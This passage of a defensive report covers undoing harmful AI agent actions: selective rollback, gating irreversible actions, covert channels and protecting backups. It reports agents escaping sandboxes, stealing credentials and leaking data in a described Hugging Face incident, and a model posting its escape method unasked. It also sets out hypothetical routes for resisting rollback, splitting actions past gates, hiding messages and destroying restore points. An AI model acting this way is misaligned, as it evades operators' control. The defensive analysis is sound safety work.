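The laboratory can sometimes avoid the choice by repairing only the results that matter most. If it is about to publish 12 results, it can correct the data and repeat those 12 experiments for $6,000, whether or not it knows they are affected. This protects the paper but leaves the other 188 results in doubt.

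### Replaying everything

Systems researchers have worked on this problem since the early 2000s, mostly to repair computers after mistakes and break-ins. In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) built a mail server that an operator could rewind, repair and replay. Their software records each user request before the mail server handles it. After a mistake, the operator restores a snapshot of the whole system, fixes the fault and replays the recorded requests. Because the log contains users' requests and not the faulty server's actions, replaying it can deliver mail that the server had wrongly rejected.

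With 10,000 simulated users, rewinding took just under ten minutes. Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as requests had arrived at peak load, so 20 days of peak traffic would take about 15 days to replay. Brown and Patterson expected that better connection handling could make replay considerably faster. But the work would still grow with everything that had happened since the change, related to the fault or not. With this method, the laboratory would have to repeat all 200 experiments.

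### Selective undo, step by step

Later systems try to find the 60. They differ in detail, but the general method has five steps:

1. While the system runs, software takes regular snapshots and records which action read and wrote what. For the laboratory, the record might show that the cleaning step wrote version 7 of the dataset, that experiment 31 read version 7, and that a summary report read the result of experiment 31.
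2. When someone notices a problem, the operator follows the record backwards from the symptom to the action that caused it.
3. The software follows the record forwards from that action and marks everything it could have influenced. Researchers call this mark taint. Here it would spread from the cleaning step to version 7, then to experiment 31 and the report.
4. The software restores the marked items from a snapshot and leaves out the bad action.
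5. It runs the legitimate actions again with corrected inputs, then does the same for anything that their new outputs affect.

### Counting too much or too little

*The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) tested this kind of tracing in six scenarios on a machine that was also running a busy photo-sharing site. Taser replays legitimate changes to files but doesn't rerun the programs that made them. A week after the incidents, restoring a whole snapshot would have undone 2,557 to 5,338 legitimate changes, depending on the scenario. The most cautious policy tested undid at most 11 legitimate changes and missed none of the harmful ones.

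These good results depended on exceptions that the researchers chose by hand. In one scenario, the attacker had edited the password file, which the computer reads at every login. A strict rule therefore marked every later login as tainted, and Taser would have undone all the work in those sessions. The researchers exempted the file, but two of the more lenient policies then missed the attacker's second login and the two files it had added. In another scenario, a web server process handled a request from the attacker and then served ordinary users. When the software treated that process as tainted from then on, the number of legitimate changes undone after a week rose from 11 to 701.

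An AI agent is likely to cause the same difficulty as that web server process. Once the research agent has read one affected result, that result is part of its conversation and could influence anything it writes afterwards. A strict rule would mark all of its later work as affected, but a lenient one would miss cases where the result changed its plans.

### Rerunning to see what changed

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, by Kim, Wang and colleagues, describes Retro, a system that reduces over-counting by checking whether a dependency made any difference. Suppose an attacker edits the password file and a user called Alice then logs in. Retro repeats the lookup of Alice's entry in the corrected file. If the result is the same, it leaves the rest of her session alone. In one test, this check cut the number of programs, functions and files that needed repair from 724 to 7.

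Retro repaired all ten attacks in the evaluation, including the six Taser scenarios. Six of the ten repairs needed no help from a person, two needed someone to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two needed someone to redo work by hand. Retro's recording slowed a conference submission website by 35% and produced 4 GB of logs a day. On the most demanding workloads, it slowed the machine by 89% to 127% and produced 100 to 150 GB a day.

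The hardest case was an attack on the program through which everyone logs in. Every later session depended on that program, so the check saved no work, and an administrator would have to repeat each session by hand. Kim and colleagues concede that this would be impractical on a real system. They assume that operators will quickly notice changes with such wide effects, since attackers who want to stay hidden usually avoid making them.

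This assumption is less safe for AI agents. The laboratory has asked its agent to work on a step that most experiments may use, so a change with wide effects would look like its assigned work. Retro also assumes that nobody has tampered with its logs or snapshots.

*Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications*, by Chandra, Kim and colleagues, describes Warp, a system that lets an administrator recover from an attack without having to find it. The administrator supplies a corrected version of a program, and Warp reruns past requests on it and repairs whatever comes out differently. The laboratory could use the same approach by putting the original cleaning step back and seeing which results change.

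Warp repaired all six attack scenarios on a wiki with 100 simulated users, and four of them left no conflicts for users to resolve. Its cost depended mainly on how far an attack had spread:

| Attack | Page visits rerun | Original computing time | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained, 100 users | 14 of 1,011 | 180 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Contained, 5,000 users | 14 of 50,011 | 8,862 seconds | 48 seconds |
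| Affecting every visit, 100 users | 1,011 of 1,011 | 174 seconds | 1,752 seconds |

In the last case, repair took about ten times as long as the original work. Chandra and colleagues blame much of this on an unoptimised prototype, but faster software would still have to rerun everything.

Some dependencies remain even when the tracing is perfect. In one test, an attack completely overwrote a wiki page, and eight users then edited it. Warp could not reapply any of their edits because they changed corrupted text that was not on the clean page. Similarly, if a researcher spends two weeks explaining a pattern that existed only in altered data, that explanation cannot be applied to the restored data.

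### How well this carries over to AI agents

The laboratory's repository, data store and scheduler run on separate machines, but Retro repairs only one machine. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE* presents an early prototype that follows dependencies between machines. *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* extends repair to connected services, some of which may be offline when repair starts. *Sanare Pluggable Intrusion Recovery for Web Applications* describes a system that uses deep learning to match each web request to the data it changed. This avoids modifying the application, but a wrong match could cause the system to miss a dependency or include a false one.

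Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so rerunning the agent's work could produce differences unrelated to the bad change. The software would then mark too much, or a person would have to judge which differences matter.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) tested partial rollback with AI agents in *Revisable by Design*. The agents planned events, arranged travel or published reports, and partway through, the user changed the instructions in a way that conflicted with something the agent had already done. One method undid everything and started again, while partial rollback went back only as far as the earliest conflicting action. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, divided among several methods, a full restart threw away an average of 11.41 completed steps per run, compared with 0.78 for partial rollback. The quality of the results was about the same, at 3.17 out of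 5 for a full restart and 3.07 for partial rollback. However, partial rollback used about 17% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

The tasks had only 12 to 15 steps and used simulated tools, and the researchers had labelled in advance how reversible each action was. The agents were also cooperating. An operator dealing with a misaligned agent would have to identify the conflicts and label the actions without trusting the agent's account of either.

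### Whether agents have done this on purpose

There seems to be no documented case of an AI agent building up dependencies so that its operators would leave a change in place. The closest behaviour in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack probably came from two agents that agreed to keep each other's altered files in place, apparently to guard against crashes. The experiments on shutdown and replacement don't show whether a model would prepare weeks ahead.

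The case for taking this risk seriously therefore rests on argument. An agent could make a restore less likely by creating dependencies, at little risk to itself, because most of the steps would look like useful work and many would be useful. No single action would break a rule, so a monitor that looks for violations might find nothing.

Planting dependencies to make a change hard to undo would take weeks of consistent effort and depend on other people's choices. The agent may also not need to plant any, since dependencies build up on any change that people use. An agent seems more likely to simply wait, or to keep poor records, than to carry out an elaborate scheme.

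It is hard to tell afterwards whether an agent deliberately made a change difficult to undo, because a lot of later work may depend on the change just because it is useful. A controlled test would be more informative. Researchers could give an agent the same project many times, and in half of the runs tell it that reviewers will decide on day 20 whether to remove one of its changes. If much more of the later work relied on that change in those runs than in the other runs, and the extra reliance served no purpose in the task, the agent would probably be trying to protect the change.

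### Limiting how much can build up

Operators can keep rollback affordable without knowing the agent's motives, most simply by reviewing its changes often. In the laboratory's example, each day adds 10 experiments and $5,000 to the cost of a full restore. After seven days, a full restore costs $40,000, which is still less than the $50,000 in expected harm, so the laboratory could afford to discard everything even if it didn't know which experiments were affected. After nine days, the restore costs $50,000 and is no longer cheaper than the expected harm.

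A weekly review can miss the altered step. If each review has a 50% chance of catching it, a change made just after one review will last 14 days on average, by which time a full restore costs $75,000. The laboratory should also stop running new experiments on the suspect data as soon as anyone has doubts, because otherwise more work will come to depend on that data during the investigation.

Staged merging slows the growth in the number of experiments that depend on a change. The laboratory could try the new cleaning step on one experiment a day and keep the old version for the rest. After 20 days, 20 experiments instead of 60 would depend directly on the change, and the team could compare results from the two versions. But good changes would also take longer to reach everyone. An agent could also behave well until the trial ended, so later changes to the same step would need another trial.

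Small, separately reversible changes make it practical to undo only the harmful ones. If each commit makes one change, the laboratory can remove a harmful edit without losing a bug fix. If the scheduler records which version of the data every experiment reads, the laboratory can list the 60 affected experiments without asking the agent. Zhai and colleagues argue that better planning can't avoid the consequences of actions that are hard to reverse. They recommend changing the tools instead, by making actions reversible where possible and leaving irreversible steps until late in the task.

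The laboratory can measure how hard a change is to undo by rehearsing the restore. Once a month, it could copy its systems, remove a change made three weeks earlier from the copy and see what stops working. This would expose unrecorded technical dependencies and show how long a real restore would take. Someone would also have to ask colleagues whether they had come to rely on the change, because the rehearsal would not reveal that.

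## Information and actions that cannot be called back

The laboratory can rehearse a restore to learn what happens to its own systems when it removes a change, but the rehearsal won't show it how to undo an email that the research agent sent to another university three weeks earlier, because the email is now in someone else's mailbox. Researchers on distributed systems (groups of computers that work together by exchanging messages) call this the output commit problem.

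### Holding output until the state behind it is final

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, trace the problem to Strom and Yemini (1985) and to a survey of recovery methods by Elnozahy and colleagues (2002). If one computer in a distributed system crashes, it restarts from an earlier state, and any other computer that acted on the lost work can go back too, but a bank outside the system can't. If a computer orders a payment of $500, crashes, and restarts from a state in which it had not yet decided to pay, the money is gone and nothing in the system accounts for it.

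The usual solution is to delay the output:

1. A program decides to send a message to the outside world, and the system puts the message in a queue.
2. The system works out which earlier states and incoming messages the decision depended on.
3. It waits until permanent storage holds enough to recreate all of them after a crash.
4. It sends the message.

After the third step, no crash can force the system back to a point before the decision. The wait is usually short, because it lasts only as long as it takes to save some records.

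The wait before releasing an AI agent's messages has no natural end. Saving records to disk doesn't make the state final, because operators may discover a harmful change a month later and roll back the agent's work. They have to choose how long to hold messages or review each one.

Suppose the research agent sends 20 messages a day and the laboratory holds each one for 24 hours. If someone discovers after six days that the agent has been acting harmfully from the start, the laboratory can cancel the last 20 messages, but the other 100 have already been sent. To stop all of them, it would have needed to hold each one for six days. A task in which the agent sends ten messages, and must wait for a reply to each before sending the next, would then take at least 60 days. Long holds are practical only for a small share of an agent's output, so operators need a way to choose what to hold.

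### Payments and approvals after a restore

A restore can also cause new external effects. Few of Wu and colleagues' tasks could show this, but Zheng and colleagues tested it directly by running Claude Code, with Qwen3-32B as its model, against a simulated bank, cloud provider and approval service.

In the payment example, a user asks the agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a unique reference number and pays. The bank uses this number to recognise duplicates. A later step crashes the agent, and the software restores it to the moment before the payment. The agent pays again with a new reference number, so the bank treats this as a separate transfer and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

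All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate, and none of the 10 without a restore did. With so few trials, the true rate after a restore could be as low as about 70%. But we would expect a high rate, because a restored agent makes up a new reference number, while an ordinary program resends the one it stored. Ordinary software could prevent this particular failure by deriving the reference from the invoice number.

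In the approval example, a manager gives an agent a single-use token that permits it to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, a dishonest employee restores the agent to the point just after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The old token worked in both trials in which the server checked only that the token was genuine. When the server also kept a record of used tokens, it refused every attempt. Two trials can't establish a rate, but the result is expected because a server without such a record has no way to detect that a token has already been used. Zheng and colleagues also cite a user's report of the same fault in Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, where a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot.

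The experiments covered one model and one agent tool, and no real money moved. The researchers' survey of 12 agent frameworks suggests that the problem is wider. They found at least 45 reported issues with tools' side effects, including resent emails and repeated charges, and no framework that guarantees an action will take effect exactly once. The reports are individual complaints, so they don't show how often the problem occurs, and some of the issues have causes other than a restore.

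Zheng and colleagues propose a defence, also called ACRFence, that would sit between the agent and outside services and record every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the record. If the agent tried to make the same payment under a new reference number, ACRFence would return the earlier result without paying again. If the recipient had changed, it would block the payment until someone explicitly started a new branch of the work. ACRFence would also warn the agent before the agent reused a spent credential.

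The researchers have not evaluated this defence, and they acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes or be fooled. The defence would also do nothing about the first payment, which is all a misaligned agent needs if it wants to pay the wrong person.

### Why copied information is the extreme case

If the research agent deletes 500 confidential records, the laboratory can restore them from a snapshot. But if the agent uploads them to an outside website without changing the data store, there is nothing to restore, because the data store already matches the snapshot.

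Copied information is also harder to get back than money. A bank knows where a payment went, and a recipient who returns the money no longer has it. But someone who returns a file can keep a copy or may have passed one on, and the laboratory has no reliable way to check.

An agent that expects a rollback could therefore send information out first, which would also reduce its reason to fight the rollback. In the earlier calculation, where a restore cut the value of the outcome from 100 to 60, interfering was worth 10 to the agent. If it has already sent out most of what it wanted to preserve, the outcome after a restore might be worth 95, and interfering would then be worth only 1.25 (0.25 × 5). Such an agent could leave every snapshot alone and cooperate fully with the restore, so its cooperation would not be evidence that it had kept the information inside the system.

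### Details posted in public

An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview published information that restoring the system could not take back, apparently without considering rollback. In an Anthropic test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured test computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model gained broad internet access from a system meant to reach only a few services, and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several public but hard-to-find websites. Nobody had asked for these posts, which Anthropic describes as an effort to demonstrate success.

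Resetting the test computer would have left the posts online. Even if the websites deleted them, someone might already have saved a copy. Anthropic could still make the details less useful by fixing the weakness they described.

An earlier version of the model published internal technical material on a public GitHub page, although the user had not wanted it public. Anthropic has urged outside users not to deploy the model where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. It expects Claude Code's automatic review of actions to reduce this risk substantially but not eliminate it.

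### What the agents took from Hugging Face

In the July 2026 attack, agents copied far more. According to OpenAI, they downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and staff messaging system. They also copied two private files (16 MB and 731 MB) connected with a cybersecurity benchmark, as well as rows from private datasets.

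Some of this material spread beyond OpenAI's machines. Agents encrypted the 16 MB file and uploaded it to a public repository on Hugging Face, and they kept stolen credentials in an account at another company. OpenAI later arranged to preserve and remove the publicly accessible files in that account.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a response that dealt mostly with access. The company closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines, and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised users to replace theirs. It found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, so it had no apparent reason to restore them. The rebuild removed the intruders from its machines but did not retrieve the four repositories.

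The practical harm may have been limited because the agents were mainly looking for answers to their test questions. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to those tests. Hugging Face was also fortunate that OpenAI controlled the copies on the agents' machines and was willing to help, whereas a criminal group would have kept everything. The copies in public places are harder to account for, because someone else could have downloaded them.

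### What operators can compensate for

Operators can compensate for a leak if they can make the information useless.

| What left | What operators can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Password or access key | Replace it and check how it was used | Whatever someone took or changed while it worked |
| Details of a software weakness | Fix the weakness | Systems whose owners have not installed the fix |
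| Answers to a test | Write new questions | Doubt about scores since the leak |
| Source code | Replace any passwords in it and fix the weaknesses it reveals | Knowledge of how the system works |
| Confidential personal data | Warn the people concerned | Strangers' knowledge of it |
| Model weights | Protect later versions better | A working copy of the model |

Credentials are the easiest case because they are useful only while some system accepts them. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. But replacing a credential doesn't reverse what someone has already done with it, and the agents had used stolen credentials to copy more data in the meantime.

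Operators must also replace the keys that create other credentials. The leftover files that gave agents administrator access to OpenAI's internal server on 19 July included a key the server uses to sign credentials. The agents could use this key to issue themselves new credentials, so replacing individual passwords would not have locked them out.

Hugging Face can change its source code, but it can't erase what someone learned by reading the old version. Rewriting a large system thoroughly enough to make that knowledge useless would take far longer than replacing a password.

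Model weights are worse to leak, because anyone with a copy can run the model indefinitely without the developer's help, or train it further to remove its safeguards. If a misaligned agent copied its own weights, shutting down or retraining the original would not affect the copy. In the Mythos Preview test, the weights were on a separate system with stronger security, and Anthropic reports that the model did not show it could reach them.

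### Sorting actions before they run

If nobody can undo an action, operators have to stop it beforehand. Several designs let agents take reversible actions freely and hold irreversible ones for review. One of them, *Parallax* (2026), saves the affected file or setting before any destructive action and recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the system. According to the paper, these snapshots can't guarantee that external effects will be reversed.

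*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility and by how much damage they could do. Software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person for approval. Using both ratings keeps trivial irreversible actions from filling the approval queue.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) divides actions into twelve classes. Drafting an email for a person is fully reversible, releasing a payment is irreversible, and filing an official report of suspicious activity is irreversible with legal effect. The highest class covers creating other agents or giving them credentials, which can multiply whatever the first agent does.

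*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) rates how reversible an action is with a score between 0 and 1 instead of fixed classes. Its software looks for a series of steps that would undo a proposed action, using a hand-written list of which actions reverse which. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a partial one such as a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an external side effect scores 0. The series gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks any action that scores below 0.80.

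The schemes can disagree about the same action because they measure different things:

| Scheme | What it measures | Email to an outsider | Request for a web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Whether a later action can reverse the effect or make up for it | Compensable, by sending a correction | Harmless |
| Waghmare and Sufi | Whether the operator can restore or compensate for everything affected, including what outsiders have learned | Irreversible, even if the operator can delete the message | Harmless at first, but irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the website is on an approved list |
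| Kang and colleagues | Whether a known series of steps would undo the change | 0 if the list marks it as an external side effect | Not checked, because it changes nothing |

Zhai and colleagues ask whether an agent can still satisfy a user who changes the instructions, and a correction may be enough for that. An operator worried about a hostile agent needs to know whether information has left the system, and a correction doesn't bring it back. Waghmare and Sufi are suspicious of web requests for the same reason. A request sends text to the website, and that text could contain something the agent has read.

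Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded benchmark runs, described earlier, suggests that this matters. It included 29 harmful actions that they could link to a successful attack. A rule that distinguished only between reading and writing would have held 18 of them for approval. Waghmare and Sufi's rule would have held all 29, and the 11 extra cases all came from treating web requests as a possible way for information to leave. Their rule would have added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

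The result is narrow. The runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the researchers left out another 18 successful attacks because they could not link them to a particular action. The replay also shows only how the rule handles an agent misled by planted instructions, not one trying to get past the rule.

A strict gate can also block legitimate work. Kang and colleagues tested theirs on simulated customer service tasks with six models and three types of business. Average task scores improved in 8 of 18 combinations, mostly for weaker models handling airline bookings. In retail, the gate blocked one model's attempts to return delivered goods 150 times, although customers can reasonably request such returns. A version that treated nearly every change as irreversible, and so refused it, improved airline scores about as much as the full version (0.087 against 0.080). The benefit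 may therefore have come from refusing more often rather than from judging reversibility well.

The laboratory can often hold an action without refusing it. It could let the research agent add emails and uploads to a queue but give it no credentials to send them. A separate program would store the exact content when the agent submits it, so that the agent can't change it after the review. The program would send the content once a person or another system had approved it, and operators could discard it before then.

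### Mislabelled and divided actions

None of these tests involved an agent that tried to make an irreversible action look reversible, but labeling mistakes are common even without one. One of the authors, with an AI system's help, rated 148 tools from Waghmare and Sufi's list, and only 75 ratings matched the list's draft labels. Another 67 were more cautious. The researchers also compared the draft labels with descriptions supplied by the tools' makers. Relying on those descriptions would have let 20 tools run without the approval that the draft labels required. An agent with a choice of tools could take irreversible actions through the ones whose labels are too lenient.

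The laboratory can reduce this risk by not letting the agent label its own actions as reversible or irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi assign the labels with fixed rules instead of a language model, which an agent could persuade, and treat any unrecognised action as irreversible. They warn that a database command that looks like a read can still change something, so the label has to depend on what the command can do. They did not test whether an agent could tamper with the software that applies the rules.

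Kang and colleagues describe another way labels can fail. Their gate can approve an action if their list shows how to undo one of its effects but omits a second, irreversible one. An agent that learned of such a gap could use it repeatedly. The researchers did not measure how well the gate resists such attacks.

An agent could also divide an irreversible action into parts that each look acceptable. Suppose the laboratory allows payments of up to $25 without review. Fifty $20 payments would all pass, and the laboratory would lose $1,000. It also needs a limit on the combined spending of every agent that can spend its money.

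Scoring a plan by its weakest step stops an agent from hiding one irreversible action among many reversible ones, but it doesn't account for small risks that add up. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being reversed successfully, the plan still scores 0.99. But if those chances are independent, the laboratory has only about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of reversing all 100 steps.

Waghmare and Sufi's rule catches one way of splitting a leak into steps, in which an agent reads confidential data and then makes a harmless-looking web request. The rule relies on a record of what the agent has read in that session. If one agent reads the data and leaves it in a shared folder, and a second agent sends it, the software would have to track the data from one agent to the other. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that agents acting together can do things that none of them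 could do alone, and recommends testing the whole system.

Agents did divide work like this in the Hugging Face attack, although there is no sign that they were trying to get past a reversibility check. According to OpenAI, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for others to use. Another group put stolen secrets in a public place, and separate agents later downloaded and decrypted them. A reviewer who saw only the work of those separate agents would have seen downloads from a public page.

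### Why outward channels are hard to close

Holding irreversible actions works only if the agent has no other way to send information out. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes this difficulty. A customer wants to run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that the program doesn't pass the data to its author. Lampson called this confinement and divided the possible leaks into three types. The program can store data where its author can read it later. It can hide data in output it is supposed to produce, such as a bill. Or it can use a covert channel, meaning an effect that nobody intended for communication, such as how heavily the program loads a shared machine.

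The laboratory can block the first type by controlling what the agent may write to. The second is harder to block because the laboratory wants the output. A reviewer who approves a report can check what it says, but may not notice a message hidden in its choice of words or the last digits of its figures. To block the third, the laboratory must find every effect that someone outside could observe.

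Lampson also pointed out that if a confined program uses another program, the laboratory must either trust that program or confine it too. The internal package server in the OpenAI incident was such a program. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach the server, which did. After the agents got out through it, OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access is not enough when agents can reach shared services that connect to the internet. As an immediate response, it denied these workloads all outbound network access and removed the package server from their environment. This is much safer, but it also prevents agents from downloading software they may legitimately need.

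Careful configuration still helps. According to Anthropic, outside testers found that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could escape sandboxes with known weaknesses or configuration errors, but found no new way out of one that was up to date and properly configured. The agents at OpenAI later found previously unknown weaknesses, so a sandbox that contains one model may fail to contain another.

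Operators who can't close a channel can still limit how much data it carries. At one bit per second, an agent could send a 256-bit access key in about four minutes. The 731 MB file taken in the Hugging Face attack would need about 185 years, and a terabyte of model weights about 250,000 years. Strict limits on outgoing data can therefore protect the weights, which nobody can replace after a leak. They do little to protect keys, which operators can replace, or facts that are both short and permanent, such as a patient's diagnosis or the central idea of an unpublished paper.

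For that kind of information, the laboratory has to limit what the agent can read. If the research agent needs medical images and their labels but not patients' names, someone can remove the names before the agent receives the dataset. The agent then can't send the names through any channel, including those the laboratory doesn't know about.

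## Keeping the undo machinery out of the agent's reach

The laboratory can protect confidential information by limiting what the research agent can read, but to protect its restore points, it has to limit what the agent can change. This limit has to cover everything a restore depends on, so no credential that the agent holds or can obtain may allow it to delete or alter restore points, shorten how long they are kept, stop the system from making new ones, reach the encryption keys, or block a restore.

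### What the requirement covers

*Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* (2024), published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, closely matches this requirement. Its advice concerns criminals rather than AI agents, but a criminal who has taken over an administrator's account can give the same commands as an agent with the same access.

| The agent must not be able to | How the laboratory could get this wrong | What the NCSC recommends |
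|---|---|---|
| Delete or alter a restore point | The account that the agent uses to clean data can also remove snapshots | Block such requests from every customer account, including administrators' |
| Shorten its retention | The agent can edit the file that sets the 30-day rule | Set retention in advance, and raise an alert if anyone changes it |
| Stop new restore points | The nightly snapshot is a job in the scheduler, where the agent can cancel jobs | Raise an alert when backups stop |
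| Reach the encryption keys | The only copy of the backup key is in the repository | Keep a copy of the master key elsewhere, such as on paper in a safe |
| Block a restore | The agent manages staff accounts and can remove the ones that have access to the backups | Agree on a separate way in, such as a passphrase that staff give by phone |

The encryption keys are easy to overlook. An agent that destroys the only key makes every backup unreadable without touching any of them.

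To check the requirement, the laboratory has to consider the permissions the agent could find as well as those it was given. PocketOS's agent, for example, found its token in a file unrelated to its task. The laboratory can start with the agent's own credentials, list everything they give access to, add any credentials stored there, and repeat until no new ones turn up. Suppose the agent can read the repository, an old script there contains the password for a file server, and a document on that server contains the backup administrator's password. The agent could then use those two passwords to delete the backups, although nobody gave it permission to.

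The list should also include programs that act on the agent's behalf. If the scheduler runs every job under an account that can delete snapshots, an agent that can submit a job can delete them too, without learning any password.

### Six levels of separation

The weakest arrangement keeps the restore points under the same user account as the agent. The operating system can't tell the agent's commands from the recovery tool's, so any command the agent runs could delete them. Restore points kept this way are still useful for undoing bad edits, but they protect against little else. *Offline backups in an online world*, a 2019 post by James L for the same British agency, describes numerous incidents in which ransomware encrypted both the original files and the connected USB and network drives that held the backups.

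If a different account on the same machine owns the restore points, the operating system blocks the agent's ordinary commands from changing or deleting them. It can also mark files as append-only, so programs can add to them but not change what is already there. An administrator can remove both protections, and an agent that installs software may need administrator rights. The two accounts also share a disk, so if the agent's experiments fill it, the next snapshot fails.

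An operator can instead run the agent in a virtual machine and take snapshots from the host, the machine that runs it. Even with administrator rights inside the virtual machine, the agent then has no command that reaches the snapshots. A flaw in the software that separates the two machines would defeat this protection, as would a host password left where the agent can read it. OpenAI reports that in July 2026 agents gained control of the machine hosting their sandbox.

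A separate cloud account for backups has its own users, passwords and permissions, so an agent that took over the laboratory's main account would still be locked out of the backups. This protection fails if the same login works for both accounts, which is common when an organisation manages all its users in one central directory. The UK's Department for Education therefore advises schools to use a separate username and password for cloud backups. *Backups & DRP in the ransomware era* (2025), from the security company NVISO, also treats isolated access as a basic principle, alongside keeping several copies.

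Immutable storage protects the restore points even if someone gets into the backup account, because not even that account's administrator can delete them before their retention date. But an agent could wait for that date to pass, or attack something the restore points depend on, such as their encryption keys.

An offline copy, such as a disk in a cupboard, has no working connection to anything the agent can reach. According to James L, cloud storage can also serve as an offline copy if it denies all connections while not in use. An offline copy becomes vulnerable when someone connects it to a machine the agent controls. It is also always somewhat out of date, so a laboratory that had to rely on a weekly disk could lose up to a week of work.

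Each of these steps makes existing restore points harder to destroy, but none ensures that new ones are good. If the agent is an administrator on the machine that holds the data, it can give the backup software whatever contents it likes.

### Where current agent tools stand

Most tools that offer rollback for agents are near the bottom of this scale, as far as their published descriptions show.

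| Tool | Where the restore points are | Likely level | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | A folder in the user's home directory | Same user account | Whether anything keeps the agent's own commands out of that folder |
| Cline | A Git repository separate from the project's own | Probably the same user account | Where that repository is, and whether the agent's terminal commands can reach it |
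| E2B | With the service that runs the virtual machine | The host or above | Which credentials can delete a snapshot, and whether the agent's machine holds one |
| AgentRewind | With a recorder between the agent and its files | Depends on the installation | Where the recordings are, and who can change them |

Nous Research describes Hermes' checkpoints as a safety net, and several of its design choices make sense for guarding against mistakes but not against a misaligned agent. The settings that turn checkpoints on and limit their history are in the same home directory as the checkpoints. If a snapshot fails, Hermes lets the agent continue so that a technical fault doesn't interrupt the user's work. To guard against a misaligned agent, the software should instead block destructive changes until a snapshot has succeeded, although any fault in the snapshot system would then stop the agent.

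Hermes users also have to choose between container isolation and checkpoints. If the agent's commands run in a container, a lightweight form of sandbox, Hermes takes no checkpoints, because the files belong to the container and not to the user's machine. A user who isolates the agent this way needs another source of restore points.

According to Wu and colleagues, Cline and E2B set no default limit on how many restore points they keep or for how long, so heavy agent activity doesn't cause old ones to be deleted. E2B makes a snapshot only when an application requests it. If the laboratory leaves those requests to the agent, it can choose not to make them.

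Zhuang and colleagues place AgentRewind's recorder between the agent and its environment, where it captures changes to the project files without any action by the agent. This helps make the record complete, but it doesn't by itself protect the recordings, which could still be on a disk that the agent can write to.

The laboratory can still use these tools to undo everyday mistakes quickly, while keeping other restore points further from the agent.

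### Who starts the backup

In many backup systems, the machine being backed up logs in to the backup store and uploads a copy of its data, so it has to hold a credential for the store. An agent that controls the machine also controls that credential.

In a pull arrangement, the backup system logs in to the agent's machine, reads the data and saves the copy on its own side. The agent's machine holds no credentials for the backup store. But the backup system can read all the laboratory's data, which makes it a valuable target. It also processes files that the agent wrote, and a flaw in that processing might let the agent break into it. The laboratory should give the backup system read-only access to the machines it copies from, and run nothing else on it.

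If pulling is impractical, the laboratory can restrict the credential used for pushing. James L recommends that backup clients should only be able to create new backups or add to existing ones, and that their credentials should work only while the storage is in use. If the nightly backup takes 30 minutes, the credential works for about 2% of the day, so ransomware that strikes at a random moment usually can't use it. But an agent that runs on the machine all day will be running during the backup too, so the time limit adds little protection against it. Almost all the protection comes from the append-only permission.

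### Locks, delays and approvals

Cloud providers implement immutable storage with object locks, where an object is a single stored file. When the laboratory saves a snapshot, it sets a date, and the storage service rejects any request to delete or change the snapshot before that date.

Amazon's storage service offers two kinds of lock. In governance mode, an account with a special permission can remove the lock early. In compliance mode, nobody, including the account owner, can remove the lock early or shorten its period.

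Allowing some accounts to lift a lock early is useful if someone locks the wrong data, but the restore points are then only as safe as those accounts. If an administrator can lift the lock and the agent can obtain that administrator's password, the laboratory has not met the requirement to keep the restore points out of the agent's reach. A lock that nobody can override meets it more fully, although closing the entire cloud account would still eventually remove the data. The laboratory should therefore not let anyone who works with the agent day to day close the account.

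Buyers should check what a vendor means by "immutable". *Ransomware Risk Management* (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, recommends storing data in an immutable format, which it explains as a database that doesn't automatically overwrite older data with new data. Such a database could still let an administrator delete every old version.

The NCSC describes two weaker protections for services that have to allow deletion. With soft delete, the data appears to be gone but can be recovered for a set period, during which no customer account can erase it. With delayed deletion, the request takes effect only after a period agreed in advance. Both work only if someone notices the deletion before the period ends, so both need an alert that will arrive even if the customer's own systems are compromised.

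A system can also require a person to approve each deletion. myctrl.tools' *CP-9(7) Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction* reproduces a NIST rule under which two qualified people must carry out any deletion of backups. It suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion less likely.

With an AI agent, collusion between two approvers is probably a smaller risk than both relying on the same false information. Suppose the agent reports that last month's snapshots are corrupt and are using up space needed for tonight's run. Two people who read only that report are likely to approve deleting the snapshots. At least one of them should open the snapshots to check, and the two should confirm their decision through a channel the agent can't write to, such as a phone call.

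### Recording beneath the operating system

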